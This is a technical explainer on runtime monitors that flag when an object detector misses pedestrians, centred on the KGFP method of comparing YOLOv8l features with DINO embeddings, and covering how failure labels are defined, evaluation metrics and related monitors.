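# Detecting object detector failures at runtime by comparing detector features with foundation-model embeddings

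## Object detectors, missed objects and checks by a second model

An object detector is a computer-vision model that draws boxes around the objects in an image and gives each box a class, such as "person" or "car", and a confidence, usually a number between 0 and 1. Cars, mobile robots and surveillance systems use detectors as an early stage, and the software that uses the list of boxes mostly assumes it is correct. However, a box may not match any real object (a false positive), or a real object may have no matching box (a missed object, or false negative). A runtime monitor is a component that assesses, while the system is running, whether the detector's output is reliable. One recent kind of monitor runs a second, general-purpose vision model on the same image and raises an alarm when the two models' results do not match.

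Suppose a car's camera captures a pedestrian stepping out between two parked vans. The detector returns a box for each van, both with confidence above 0.9, but no box for the pedestrian. The braking software finds no person in the list and holds the speed. The list would be the same if the pedestrian weren't there, so nothing downstream has a reason to slow the car. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) calls such cases silent failures and introduces a monitor, KGFP, to catch them.

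Track tests in the United States produced a similar situation. Kidd and Spivey (2025), in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, drove three small SUVs at 40 km/h towards an adult mannequin crossing a road in the dark. All three had forward-facing cameras, and two also had radar. When the mannequin wore black clothing with reflective strips on its limbs and joints, the Honda CR-V and the Mazda CX-5 never slowed, whatever the street lighting, although both had slowed in some trials for plain black clothing. The Subaru Forester avoided the mannequin in all but one of its trials. Kidd and Spivey suspect that the strips broke the human outline into segments. The Honda had earlier earned an "advanced" rating for night-time pedestrian braking from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), according to IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart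 pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025); the dummies in that standard test wear black shirts and blue trousers. Kidd and Spivey measured the cars' speed but not the detectors' output, so the detector may have missed the mannequin or a later stage may have discarded a correct detection.

### From pixels to boxes

A detector first turns the image into feature maps, which are grids whose cells each hold a few hundred numbers describing one part of the image. YOLOv8l, the detector that KGFP monitors, resizes each image to 640 by 640 pixels and computes three feature maps: one of 80 by 80 cells for small objects, one of 40 by 40 for medium ones, and one of 20 by 20 for large ones. Each cell holds 256 numbers in the finest grid and 512 in the other two. These maps are the detector features that many monitors use as input.

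*What's in the Black Box?* (Miller, Moghadam and colleagues, 2022) traces the next steps in two older detectors, Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet. Each detector lays a dense set of candidate boxes over the feature maps. RetinaNet keeps all of them, 163,206 for a 640-by-480-pixel image, while Faster R-CNN uses a small extra network to pick the 1,000 that look most like objects. One component then shifts the edges of each candidate to fit the object more tightly. Another, the classifier, scores the candidate for every class and for "background". The detector drops every candidate whose best class score falls below a fixed confidence threshold. If several remaining boxes of the same class overlap heavily, it keeps the one with the highest score and deletes the rest.

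A detector can miss an object at any of these steps. On COCO, a widely used benchmark of everyday photographs, Faster R-CNN missed 28.8% of the objects and RetinaNet 32.7%, and Miller and colleagues traced each miss to the step that caused it. The most common cause was a candidate box that covered the object well but was scored as background, which accounted for 58% of the misses for Faster R-CNN and 78% for RetinaNet. In another 20% and 6% of the misses, respectively, no candidate box had covered the object. Badly adjusted box edges caused almost none of the misses. In images from robots in underground tunnels, the background error was more common, accounting for 83% to 95% of misses. YOLOv8 generates its candidates without the preset boxes that these two detectors use, so its exact shares may differ.

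Confidence scores are of limited use for finding missed objects, because each score belongs to a box and a pedestrian without a box has none. The vans in the example keep their scores of 0.9 whether or not somebody is standing between them. *TRIM* (2026), a paper on monitoring lidar-based detectors, also notes that a miss may leave no candidate detection at all. Lowering the threshold recovers some objects whose candidates were discarded, but it also lets through many candidates that cover only background, as nearly all of RetinaNet's 163,206 do. Even a box with a high score may be wrong, since neural networks can give wrong outputs with high confidence, as *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2025) points out.

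In the same analysis, whenever Faster R-CNN classified a real object as background, its proposal network had already picked out that region as a likely object. The detector therefore still contained some information about the missed object that was absent from its output, which is a good reason for a monitor to read the detector's features as well as its output boxes.

### Measuring misses and alarms

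Evaluators decide whether a predicted box matches an object by computing its intersection over union (IoU) with the object's annotated box, which is the area where the two boxes overlap divided by the total area they cover. Suppose the annotated box around a person is 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, and the predicted box is the same size but sits 10 pixels to the right. The overlap is 30 × 100 = 3,000 pixels and the total area is 4,000 + 4,000 − 3,000 = 5,000, so the IoU is 0.6. This box counts as a match in most evaluations, which require an IoU of at least 0.5. If the predicted box were 20 pixels to the right instead, the IoU would be 2,000 / 6,000, or 0.33, and the person would count as missed even though the predicted box covers half of the annotated one.

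Recall is the share of annotated objects that the detector finds. If a set of images contains 25 annotated people and the detector finds 20 of them, person recall is 80%. Calculating recall requires annotations, which aren't available on the road, so a monitor has to infer failure from something else.

An image counts as safe if the detector found every safety-critical object in it, and unsafe if the detector missed at least one. The monitor's false-alarm rate, or false positive rate (FPR), is the share of safe images that it wrongly flags. If the monitor flags 40 of 800 safe images and 120 of 200 unsafe ones, its false-alarm rate is 40 / 800 = 5%. This differs from the share of alarms that are false, which is 40 / 160 = 25%.

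Most monitors produce a failure score first and turn it into an alarm with a threshold. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well the score separates unsafe images from safe ones without fixing a threshold. It equals the probability that a random unsafe image gets a worse score than a random safe one. Suppose higher scores are worse, two unsafe images score 0.9 and 0.4, and three safe ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The unsafe image scores worse in five of the six possible pairs (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A score that carried no information would have an AUROC of about 0.5.

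### What a monitor can check

Engineers use the word "monitor" for components that do different jobs. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) separate three questions, and doing so clears up much of the confusion in this literature.

**Is the system within its specified operating conditions?** Designers specify where and when a system should work, and the monitor checks whether it is within those limits. For a detector that finds the runway during landing, Dario and colleagues checked the aircraft's position and attitude against a permitted approach path, which requires no image. Such checks can fail. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), is examining whether a component of Tesla's Full Self-Driving software fails to detect when poor visibility has degraded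 the system and to warn the driver. The investigation has not established a defect. Its file lists nine incidents, one of them fatal. According to FOX 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system* (2026), the agency opened the case in October 2024 and later raised it to an engineering analysis, a step required before a recall.

**Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection** checks whether an input resembles the training data. Dario and colleagues used a simple version that computes four properties of each image, including brightness and the amount of edges, and flags extreme values. Other shifts are harder to measure. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian detector trained in summer and then used on people in winter clothes. The image is sharp and "person" is a known class, but the people look different.

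Whether a detector will fail on an input depends on the detector as much as on the image, because two detectors can miss different people in the same frame. An image's unfamiliarity is only a rough guide to failure, since detectors handle some unfamiliar images and fail on some ordinary ones. Dario and colleagues count any method that uses a model's internal features or outputs as a way to predict that model's failures, including many methods published as out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. They argue that evaluators should judge these methods by how well they separate the model's correct predictions from its incorrect ones.

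Their runway experiment gives an idea of how much the errors caught by the three monitors overlap. The detector made an error on 20.2% of 2,212 test images. Each monitor alone caught errors on between 4.0% and 4.6% of all images, and the three together caught 9.7%, so to a large extent they were catching different errors. Together they also rejected many images that the detector had handled correctly, amounting to 31.1% of all images. The monitor that read the detector's features rejected the fewest of these, at 6.6% of all images. But on images that the researchers had degraded with noise, blur or fog, it usually caught far fewer errors than the check on image properties.

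### Early monitors for missed objects

Early researchers on the third question mostly looked for something to compare the detector with. In *Failing to Learn*, Ramanagopal, Anderson and colleagues (2018) used the detector's own output on a neighbouring image. For the time cue, a tracker followed a car from earlier frames and predicted its current position, and a missing box there suggested a miss. For the stereo cue, they checked whether a car detected in the right camera's image was also detected in the left one. Many such disagreements are tracker errors or false boxes, so a small classifier used the position, size and overlap of the boxes to separate real misses from the rest. They trained everything on video game images and tested it on real driving footage. With the best of three detectors, the time cue reached an average precision of 0.94, where 1 means that every real miss ranks ahead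 of every false alarm.

They tested only cars. A more serious limit, which they acknowledge, is that the check has no disagreement to detect if the detector misses an object in every frame and view. The check would therefore miss a mannequin whose clothing defeats the detector in every frame.

In *Per-frame mAP Prediction for Continuous Performance Monitoring of Object Detection During Deployment* (2021), Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub dropped the second view and trained an alarm on the detector's own features. For each frame, they took the last feature map of the backbone, the part of the detector that processes the pixels, and summarised each channel by its mean, maximum and standard deviation. A small classifier used these values to predict whether the frame was among those with the lowest mean average precision (mAP), an accuracy score that drops with missed objects, false boxes and badly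 placed boxes. The AUROC was between 0.795 and 0.902 when the training and test images came from the same driving dataset. It ranged from 0.587, not much above chance, to 0.856 when they came from different datasets.

Rahman and colleagues also tried the detector's average confidence as the alarm signal. In the same-dataset tests, its AUROC was only 0.32 to 0.67, and it did worse than chance on one of the two datasets. This is a fairly direct test of confidence, although the target was low accuracy in general rather than missed objects in particular. Because mAP averages over classes, the overall score can be good even when the detector misses a person. *LFA* (2026), a later monitor of the same family, therefore labels a frame as an error whenever any annotated object has no matching detection.

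In *Preventing Errors in Person Detection*, Schwaiger, Matic and colleagues (2023) compared the outputs of two models with different tasks. One detector found whole people and the other found heads, hands, torsos and other body parts. A body part detected outside every person box triggered an alarm. For comparison, they also checked the person detector against a second, separately trained person detector. On COCO, the body-part check flagged 40% to 44% of the images with a missed person, depending on the type of detector, and the second person detector flagged 3% to 20%.

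Some of that difference comes from the body-part check being more sensitive. Going by Schwaiger and colleagues' published counts, it also flagged about 3% to 6% of the images without a miss, against roughly 1% or less for the second person detector. The gap in caught misses is still large, probably because two models with the same task and the same training images tend to overlook the same people. A second network was not essential. A single model that they trained on people and body parts together flagged 45% to 52% of the images in which it missed someone, so the different task seems to have mattered more than the second network.

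### Embeddings and general vision models

A body-part detector needs training images with annotated body parts. Another kind of comparison uses a foundation model, which developers train once on broad data and reuse for many tasks. Given an image, such a model usually produces an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the image. The version of DINO that KGFP uses produces 768 numbers per image. Images with similar content tend to get embeddings that point in similar directions, though no single number means much by itself.

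Cosine similarity measures this. For two vectors a and b it is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a dot product of 24 and a length of 5 each, so their cosine similarity is 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96, which means they point in nearly the same direction. For (3, 4) and (−4, 3), which are at a right angle, it is 0. Doubling a vector doesn't change the similarity, which depends only on direction. The comparison makes sense only within one space. The tenth number of a DINO embedding and the tenth number in a detector's feature map are unrelated, so a monitor that compares two models must first learn to map their features into a common space.

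DINO, which Mathilde Caron and colleagues introduced in 2021, is self-supervised, meaning that it learns from images without labels. Training uses two copies of one network, called the student and the teacher. Each copy receives different crops of the same photograph, and the student is adjusted until its output matches the teacher's. The teacher's weights are a slow running average of the student's. If both copies produced the same output for every photograph, they would match perfectly but learn nothing, so training also rescales the teacher's outputs to keep them varied. The network ends up encoding whatever persists from one crop of a scene to another.

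CLIP, which Alec Radford and colleagues published in the same year, learns from images paired with text. One network embeds the image and another embeds its caption. Training raises the cosine similarity between each image and its own caption and lowers it between that image and the other captions in the batch. CLIP's embedding therefore reflects what people tend to write about a picture. Zimmermann and colleagues suspect that this makes it less sensitive than DINO to details that captions leave out, such as a half-hidden person or an odd pose, but they did not test this separately.

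A model of this kind can serve as the second source for checking the detector. It needs no second camera, no earlier sighting of the same pedestrian and no annotated body parts, and because it was trained for a different goal, there is some reason to expect its blind spots to differ from the detector's. It is less clear whether such a model would be enough on its own. Rahman and colleagues also trained their alarm on features from separate networks, built to recognise objects or places, and these did worse than the detector's own features. The idea is therefore to compare the two sources. KGFP, for instance, learns to map the detector features and the DINO embedding into one space and treats a low cosine similarity between them as a warning. If the pedestrian between the vans affects the DINO embedding but has too little effect on the detector features, the similarity should be low. The warning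 applies to the whole frame and doesn't include a box showing where the person is.

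## Defining a failure and labelling the training images

KGFP learns from images labelled safe or unsafe, so its alarms depend on how its designers labelled those images. They had to define a failure, apply that definition to tens of thousands of images, and decide which images to use.

### Why the target is detector error

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue against training a monitor to flag unfamiliar images, even though networks do worse on them. They define a model's scope as the set of inputs on which its output is correct, and they call the task of flagging all other inputs out-of-model-scope detection. Two detectors trained on the same data can miss different people, so replacing one with the other can change which images an ideal failure monitor flags, but it doesn't change which ones an ideal out-of-distribution (OOD)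 detector flags.

An OOD detector also needs a boundary between familiar and unfamiliar images, which is hard to place. As Guérin and colleagues brightened the test images of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, a classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. The images don't clearly become out-of-distribution at any of these steps. It is much easier to determine whether the classifier got an image right.

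To see how much the choice of target matters, they simulated a perfect OOD detector and counted how many of a classifier's errors it would catch. They paired each of three familiar datasets with nine unfamiliar ones: three with unknown classes, three with brightened, blurred or pixelated images, and three with images altered to fool the network. With two networks, this gave 54 scenarios. In the 18 scenarios with unknown classes, the perfect detector caught a median of less than 93% of the errors. It did worse in the other 36, where it also rejected many images that the network had classified correctly.

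The 7% figure probably understates the problem, because it depends on the mix of images, and most deployed systems receive far more images of familiar classes than of unknown ones. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 60 of 1,000 familiar images and, inevitably, on every image of an unknown class. If the test adds 1,000 unknown-class images, a perfect OOD detector catches 1,000 of 1,060 errors, or 94%. If it adds only 50, the same detector catches 50 of 110, or 45%.

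Guérin and colleagues also ranked six real monitors by how well they detected unfamiliar images and then by how well they detected errors, and the two rankings differed. All of this work was on image classification. The case against OOD targets is at least as strong for person detection, because a frame can contain an unknown object and the detector may still find every person in it.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) adds that many of these methods don't measure unfamiliarity either, because they measure unusual features or unconfident predictions, which familiar images can produce and unfamiliar ones may not. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024) argues that a good confidence estimate should expose both unfamiliar inputs and errors on familiar ones. The papers disagree less than their titles suggest, because Guérin and colleagues also want unfamiliar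 images in the tests. They object only to counting an image as a failure simply because it is unfamiliar.

### From boxes to a label

Turning this target into labels takes four steps:

1. Run the detector, with its weights frozen, on every annotated image, and discard boxes below a confidence threshold.
2. Keep only the safety-critical classes, in both the predictions and the annotations.
3. Match the remaining boxes to the annotated objects by IoU.
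4. Mark the image unsafe if any annotated object has no match, and safe otherwise.

Zimmermann and colleagues keep only people and set both the confidence threshold and the IoU threshold at 0.5. If P(x) is the set of annotated people in image x, and B(x) the set of predicted person boxes with a confidence of at least 0.5, their label is

z(x) = 1 (unsafe) if min over y in P(x) of [ max over b in B(x) of IoU(b, y) ] < 0.5, and z(x) = 0 (safe) otherwise.

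The inner maximum selects the best box for each person, and the outer minimum selects the person whose best box is worst. If there are no boxes, the maximum is 0. False boxes do not affect the label.

The formula does not specify whether one box may count for two people. Suppose one person stands almost behind another, so that their annotated boxes are the same size and only 10 pixels apart, with an IoU of 0.6. A single box drawn exactly around the person in front would match both. Most evaluators do not allow this. *TIDE* (Bolya, Foley and colleagues, 2020) describes a scheme in which each annotated object gets at most one detection, the one with the highest overlap, and any other detection of it counts as a false positive. *LFA* uses a similar greedy matching within each class. Under one-to-one matching, the person behind counts as missed, which seems right for a safety monitor.

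### One frame under several rules

Suppose a car's camera records four people. The detector returns three person boxes, one of them with low confidence.

| Person | Position | Confidence of best box | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 m ahead, 1 m to the left | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| B | 25 m ahead, 3 m to the right | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| C | 30 m ahead, 9 m to the right | no box | 0 |
| D | 70 m ahead, 2 m to the left | 0.35 | 0.70 |

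The label depends on the rule:

| Rule | People missed | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Any miss, IoU 0.5, confidence 0.5 (KGFP) | C, D | unsafe |
| Number of misses | C, D | 2 |
| Any miss, confidence lowered to 0.3 | C | unsafe |
| Any miss within 50 m ahead and 5.5 m to each side | none | safe |
| Any miss, IoU raised to 0.75 | B, C, D | unsafe |
| The same corridor, IoU raised to 0.75 | B | unsafe |

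The detector's output is identical in every row. The confidence threshold determines whether D counts as found, so it should match the one the deployed system uses. If the braking software accepts boxes with a confidence of 0.3 or higher, labels made at 0.5 will train the monitor to raise alarms about people whose boxes the software already accepts.

*TRIM*, the monitor for lidar-based detectors, counts only road users in a corridor reaching 50 metres ahead of the vehicle and 5.5 metres to each side. Its detector works in three dimensions, so it matches predictions to objects by position instead of IoU. A prediction counts as a detection if it has the right class, scores above 0.1 and lies within 3 metres of the object's centre. In tests of distance limits between 1 and 4 metres, the monitor's AUROC rose as the limit got shorter. A monitor's results therefore depend partly on how its designers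 defined a miss, and results obtained under different rules aren't directly comparable.

A fixed corridor keeps irrelevant misses out of the labels, but it can also leave out people who are about to enter the car's path. At 40 km/h the car draws level with C in 2.7 seconds. C would have to run at about 3 metres per second to be in front of it by then, which a child chasing a ball can do. The rule also needs distances, which COCO's photographs don't include, so KGFP couldn't have used a corridor on this dataset. It could have ignored people below a certain size in the image instead.

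### What spoils the labels

Every rule assumes complete annotations, but the actual annotations miss some objects. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2025) reports a human re-check of the pedestrians in 1,497 images from KITTI, a driving dataset also used to train the LFA monitor. The original annotations contained 896 pedestrians. Excluding very small figures and regions that KITTI marks as unlabelled, the re-check found another 228 with no box and 156 with a badly placed one.

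In a larger follow-up, *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) re-annotated COCO's validation images, with at least 11 people judging the class of each object. The number of annotated people rose from 11,004 to 16,667, partly because COCO draws a single box around a crowd. Small objects account for much of the rest of the increase. Across all classes, the missing boxes amounted to 44% of the original total, but only 7% when counting only objects at least 40 pixels tall on which the annotators largely agreed. A rule restricted to large, nearby people should therefore be less affected by missing boxes. The study did not cover COCO's training images, from which KGFP takes its labels, but there is little reason to expect them to be cleaner.

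An unannotated person makes the label wrong only if the detector misses that person too. The image then counts as safe, and the monitor learns to accept it. If the image is in the test set, a correct alarm counts as a false one. If the detector finds the person, the extra box doesn't affect the label. *LFA* presents two KITTI frames as false alarms caused by missing annotations and suggests that the monitor may be picking up gaps in perception. But the detector had found the unannotated objects in both frames, so the missing annotations don't by themselves make the alarms correct.

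Badly placed boxes cause the opposite error. If an annotator's box covers only the top 45 pixels of a person 100 pixels tall, a perfect detection has an IoU of 0.45 with it and the image is labelled unsafe. The detector's box may also be misplaced. Bolya and colleagues call a box of the right class a localisation error if its IoU with an object is between 0.1 and 0.5, and they call an object "missed" only if it has no such near match. When Miller and colleagues sorted undetected COCO objects this way, only 47% (Faster R-CNN) and 52% (RetinaNet) were missed in this narrower sense. Another 40% or so had a poorly overlapping box, sometimes of the wrong class. Some of those boxes presumably belonged to a neighbouring object. Still, a box over half a pedestrian is much more useful to a braking system than no box, and KGFP labels the two cases the same way.

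The label also treats all misses alike. An image is labelled unsafe whether the detector finds nine people and misses a distant tenth, or misses the only person, two metres from the car. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that this binary label may be too coarse and suggest predicting the number or location of misses instead.

A less obvious problem is that an image with more people is more likely to be labelled unsafe. If the detector misses each person with a probability of 10%, independently of the others, an image with one person is unsafe 10% of the time and an image with ten people 65% of the time. A monitor could therefore score well just by estimating how many people are in the picture. There is a hint of this effect in *TRIM*, where frames with misses tend to contain more objects. *TRIM* suggests this is why the detector's top confidence did worse than chance as an alarm signal.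 Comparing KGFP with a simple count of the detected people would show how much of its performance comes from crowding, but the KGFP paper doesn't include that baseline.

A graded target might help with this. *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence* (2019) introduced ConfidNet, a small network that learns to predict the probability a classifier gives to the correct class. Training it on a right-or-wrong label instead gave worse results on two of the datasets, and the authors suspect that the graded value carries more information about each example. For detectors, the target could be the number of missed people or the IoU of the worst-covered person.

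One label is often much rarer than the other. Only 3,040 of TRIM's 22,507 training frames, or 13.5%, contain a miss, so a monitor that never raised an alarm would be right 86.5% of the time. To counter this, TRIM's developers sample both kinds of frame equally often and use a loss function that gives more weight to hard examples. LFA's developers multiply the loss on unsafe frames by the ratio of safe to unsafe frames, which would be 6.4 for TRIM's data. On COCO the imbalance may be milder or even reversed, because YOLOv8l misses about a third of the people in the validation images, which contain four people on average.

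### Which images the labels come from

Zimmermann and colleagues took their labels from 64,115 COCO training images with annotated people. They used 90% of these images to train KGFP and the other 10% to set its alarm threshold. However, this means KGFP learned to recognise failures from images whose correct annotations had already been used to train the detector, YOLOv8l.

Networks usually make fewer errors on the images they were trained on. One of the classifiers that Guérin and colleagues used got 127 of its 50,000 training images wrong (0.25%), compared with 6.3% of the test images. *Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models* (2020), a later paper on ConfidNet, reports a classifier that was 95.56% accurate on its training images and 65.96% accurate on validation images. Failure labels taken from the training images would have put that classifier's error rate at about 4%, rather than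 the 34% or so it had on validation images.

If the gap is very large, the monitor runs out of failures to learn from. *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks* (2018) reports that once a network classifies every training image correctly, its confidence estimates degrade and are low even for easy images. KGFP probably didn't have this problem, because people in COCO are often small or half hidden and a detector will miss some of them even after training. Bias is the more likely problem. The people a detector still misses in its training images are probably the hardest ones, or ones with faulty annotations. In new images it also misses people of moderate difficulty, and the monitor gets few examples of those misses. This bias wouldn't inflate KGFP's test results, which come from separate images, but it may have made the monitor worse. It also affects the alarm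 threshold.

*LFA* avoids the problem by using separate images. On KITTI, it fine-tuned the detector on 60% of the images, took the monitor's labels from another 20%, and tested on the remaining 20%. This left about 1,500 images for training the monitor, compared with almost 58,000 for KGFP. Holding images back doesn't always help. When ConfidNet was trained on a held-out tenth of the data, its performance generally dropped, because an accurate classifier makes few errors on a small set. It improved only on the dataset with the 30-point gap, by 0.17 percentage points.

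Another option is to divide the data into five parts, train five detectors that each skip one part, and label each image using the detector that wasn't trained on it. This would make all the images usable, but the labels would describe the failures of five substitute detectors, which Guérin and colleagues' argument suggests may differ from those of the deployed detector. For a detector trained on a public dataset, annotating new images from where it will be deployed is probably a better use of money. An easier first step would be to compare the share of unsafe images in COCO's training and validation sets, which Zimmermann and colleagues don't report. If the two shares were close, the choice of images would matter little for KGFP.

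## Computing a failure score from the detector's features and an independent embedding

While the car is driving, KGFP works without labels, using only the feature maps YOLOv8l has already computed for the frame and a DINO embedding of the same frame. A small network turns each input into a vector of 64 numbers, and the cosine similarity of the two vectors gives the failure score.

### Why a direct comparison fails

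Cosine similarity requires two vectors of the same length, but YOLOv8l's three feature maps contain about 2.66 million numbers per frame and the DINO embedding contains 768.

Equal length wouldn't be enough, because the axes of each network are arbitrary. Suppose one model gives a street scene the vector (1, 0) and a kitchen the vector (0, 1). A second training run could equally well produce (0, 1) for the street and (−1, 0) for the kitchen. This is the first arrangement rotated by 90 degrees, so the two scenes are equally far apart in both models. But the cosine similarity between the two models' street vectors is 0, as if the pictures had nothing in common.

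Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, measured this effect with two sets of word embeddings, FastText and Word2Vec. For about 20,000 English words, the average cosine similarity between a word's vector in one set and its vector in the other was 0.01. They then described each word by its similarities to 300 fixed anchor words, calculated separately within each set, and the average similarity between these descriptions was 0.86. The two sets had much the same arrangement of words and differed mainly in their axes.

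A monitor could use anchor images in the same way, without any training. It would then measure how far the two models' arrangements differ for a given frame, but they may differ for reasons unrelated to a missed person. A monitor could instead learn the conversion from examples. According to *Connecting Neural Models Latent Geometries with Relative Geodesic Representations* (2025), a linear map is often enough to convert one network's embeddings into another's.

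A detector and DINO are probably harder to match than two networks with similar tasks, because their training aims conflict. YOLOv8l has to place boxes correctly, so its features must record position, whereas DINO's training works against this. In *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021) give the teacher only large crops, typically more than half of the photograph, while the student also gets small crops and has to match the teacher's output. A crop that contains only the bonnet of a van should therefore produce nearly the same output as the whole street.

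### From three feature maps to two vectors

Zimmermann and colleagues use the three YOLOv8l maps described earlier, which they call P3, P4 and P5. The last column of the table gives the number of cells covered by a distant pedestrian who is 20 pixels wide and 50 pixels tall in the 640-by-640 image.

| Map | Grid | Numbers per cell | Pixels per cell | Cells covered by the pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
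| P3 | 80 × 80 | 256 | 8 × 8 | 2.5 × 6 |
| P4 | 40 × 40 | 512 | 16 × 16 | 1.3 × 3 |
| P5 | 20 × 20 | 512 | 32 × 32 | 0.6 × 1.6 |

Only P3 covers the pedestrian's body with several cells. In P5 the pedestrian shares a cell with the vans on either side, but P5 captures more of the surroundings, such as the row of parked vehicles and the kerb. KGFP therefore uses an operation called attention to let the maps exchange information before it merges them.

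In an attention step, the network computes three short lists of numbers for every item: a query, a key and a value. It takes the dot product of one item's query with each item's key, converts the results into weights that add up to 1, multiplies each value by its weight, and sums them. If the dot products with three items are 2, 0 and 0, the weights are about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11, so the result consists mostly of the first item's value. Training determines how the network computes queries, keys and values, and therefore which items influence each other.

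After this exchange, KGFP fuses the three maps into one, cuts the fused map into 4×4 patches and applies self-attention, which lets each patch draw on all the others. It then applies cross-attention, in which the detector's patches provide the queries and the DINO embedding provides the only key and the only value.

With a single key, the attention weight for every patch is 1, whatever the query. Each patch therefore receives the same converted copy of the DINO embedding. This step mixes a general description of the scene into the detector's features, but it can't match a patch to the corresponding part of the scene. *ReAP* (2026), a later failure monitor for robots, could make such matches because it takes a separate DINOv2 vector for each small region of the camera image, and 32 learned queries draw on all of them with varying weights. However, ReAP doesn't compare these features with a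 detector's, and it averages the 32 results into one vector before scoring. In KGFP, the mixing also puts DINO information into the detector's side of the comparison, so the check is not fully independent.

DINO processes the frame separately. The version with a 768-number embedding divides its input into squares of 16 by 16 pixels and adds a class token, which gathers information from all the squares over twelve layers of attention. The token's final value is the embedding. At 224 by 224 pixels, the size of the large crops in DINO's training, the frame has 196 squares, and the distant pedestrian shrinks to about 7 by 18 pixels, half the area of one square. Zimmermann and colleagues give a larger input size, 518 by 518, at which the same pedestrian measures about 16 by 40 pixels.

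It is hard to say how much a person of this size changes the 768 numbers. Caron and colleagues found that the class token's attention in the last layer traces the outlines of objects, although the network was never given outlines to learn from. *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* (2025) reports that object masks made from these attention maps overlapped with the true masks by 45.9%, compared with 27.3% for a similar network trained on labels. Different parts of the attention also picked out different regions, including small and half-hidden ones. So DINO does process such detail, but KGFP receives only the final vector, whose 768 numbers have to summarize 196 or more squares.

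Two more small networks, the encoders, map the detector's patches and the DINO embedding to 64 numbers each. Training leaves the weights of YOLOv8l and DINO frozen and adjusts only the attention steps, the fusion and the encoders, which together have about 2.6 million weights, compared with about 86 million in DINO. The detector has to stay frozen because the labels record the misses of one particular set of weights and would not be valid for another. Freezing it also lets engineers add KGFP to a working detector without changing any of its boxes.

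### The score and the loss

Let u be the vector from the detector's side, v the vector from DINO's side, and θ the angle between them. KGFP converts their cosine similarity, s = cos θ, into a probability:

p = (1 − s) / 2

The value p is 0 if the two vectors point the same way and 1 if they point in opposite directions. Zimmermann and colleagues describe p as the probability that the image is safe, but this must be a slip, because a perfectly matched pair would then have no chance of being safe, and everywhere else in their paper a wide angle means danger. Their labels use z = 1 for unsafe images, so p is the probability that the image is unsafe.

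Training minimises the binary cross-entropy between this probability and the label:

L = −z ln p − (1 − z) ln(1 − p)

For a safe image only the second term counts, and for an unsafe image only the first. Three example images give these values:

| s | Angle | p (unsafe) | Loss if the image is safe | Loss if it is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 18.2° | 0.025 | 0.03 | 3.69 |
| 0.843 | 32.5° | 0.079 | 0.08 | 2.54 |
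| 0.2 | 78.5° | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.92 |

An unsafe image whose vectors nearly coincide produces by far the largest loss, so training gives the most weight to misses that the monitor would not have flagged. Because p equals sin²(θ/2), it rises slowly as the angle θ between the vectors grows from zero, and at small angles doubling θ roughly quadruples p.

None of the three images reaches a p of 0.5, but KGFP may still reject some of them because its alarm threshold can be lower. If nearly all safe images have an s above 0.9, an image with an s of 0.843 is unusual, even though its nominal probability of being unsafe is only 8%.

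The loss for an unsafe image approaches zero only as s approaches −1, so training pushes the image's two vectors past perpendicular and towards opposite directions. Perpendicular vectors give p = 0.5, the value a network with no information would output.

The loss doesn't require s to measure how much the two models agree about an image. CLIP's loss includes mismatched pairs that have to score low, but KGFP's uses only matched pairs labelled safe or unsafe. Suppose the encoder on DINO's side gave the same 64 numbers for every image. The loss could still become small if the other encoder learned to produce vectors that point along that fixed direction for safe images and away from it for unsafe ones. The cosine would then be the output of an ordinary classifier rather than a measure of misalignment between the two models.

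An experiment could tell these cases apart by pairing the detector features of one safe image with the DINO embedding of a very different safe image and checking whether s drops. If s stayed high, KGFP would not be comparing the content of the two images. The published ablations, which remove or replace one component at a time, don't include this test.

### Does an unfamiliar image trigger the alarm by default?

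Zimmermann and colleagues argue that the cosine should flag unfamiliar images even if KGFP was never trained on examples of them. If an image is unlike anything in one network's training data, that network's vector should be unrelated to the other network's vector. Unrelated vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly always close to perpendicular, so the cosine would be near zero and KGFP would raise an alarm.

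The geometry is correct for random vectors. If we rotate the axes so that u lies along the first one, the cosine between u and a random unit vector v is v's first coordinate. The squares of v's 64 coordinates sum to 1, so by symmetry each averages 1/64. The cosine therefore has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of √(1/64) = 0.125. About 95% of random pairs have a cosine between −0.25 and 0.25, or an angle between roughly 76 and 104 degrees. A value of 0.843 is almost seven standard deviations from the mean, so random vectors would almost never be mistaken for a match.

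However, trained encoders don't produce random vectors, even for strange inputs. In *Mind the Gap*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) compared all pairs of embeddings within each of three trained networks, using 5,000 images and captions from COCO. The average cosine was 0.56 for a standard image network (ResNet), 0.47 for CLIP's image network and 0.51 for its text network, whereas random directions would average close to 0. Even the least similar pair in each network had a positive cosine, so each network's embeddings lay in a narrow cone. The cone remained when they replaced the images with random noise. In a ResNet with random weights the average was 0.99, so the effect comes from the structure of the networks as well as from training.

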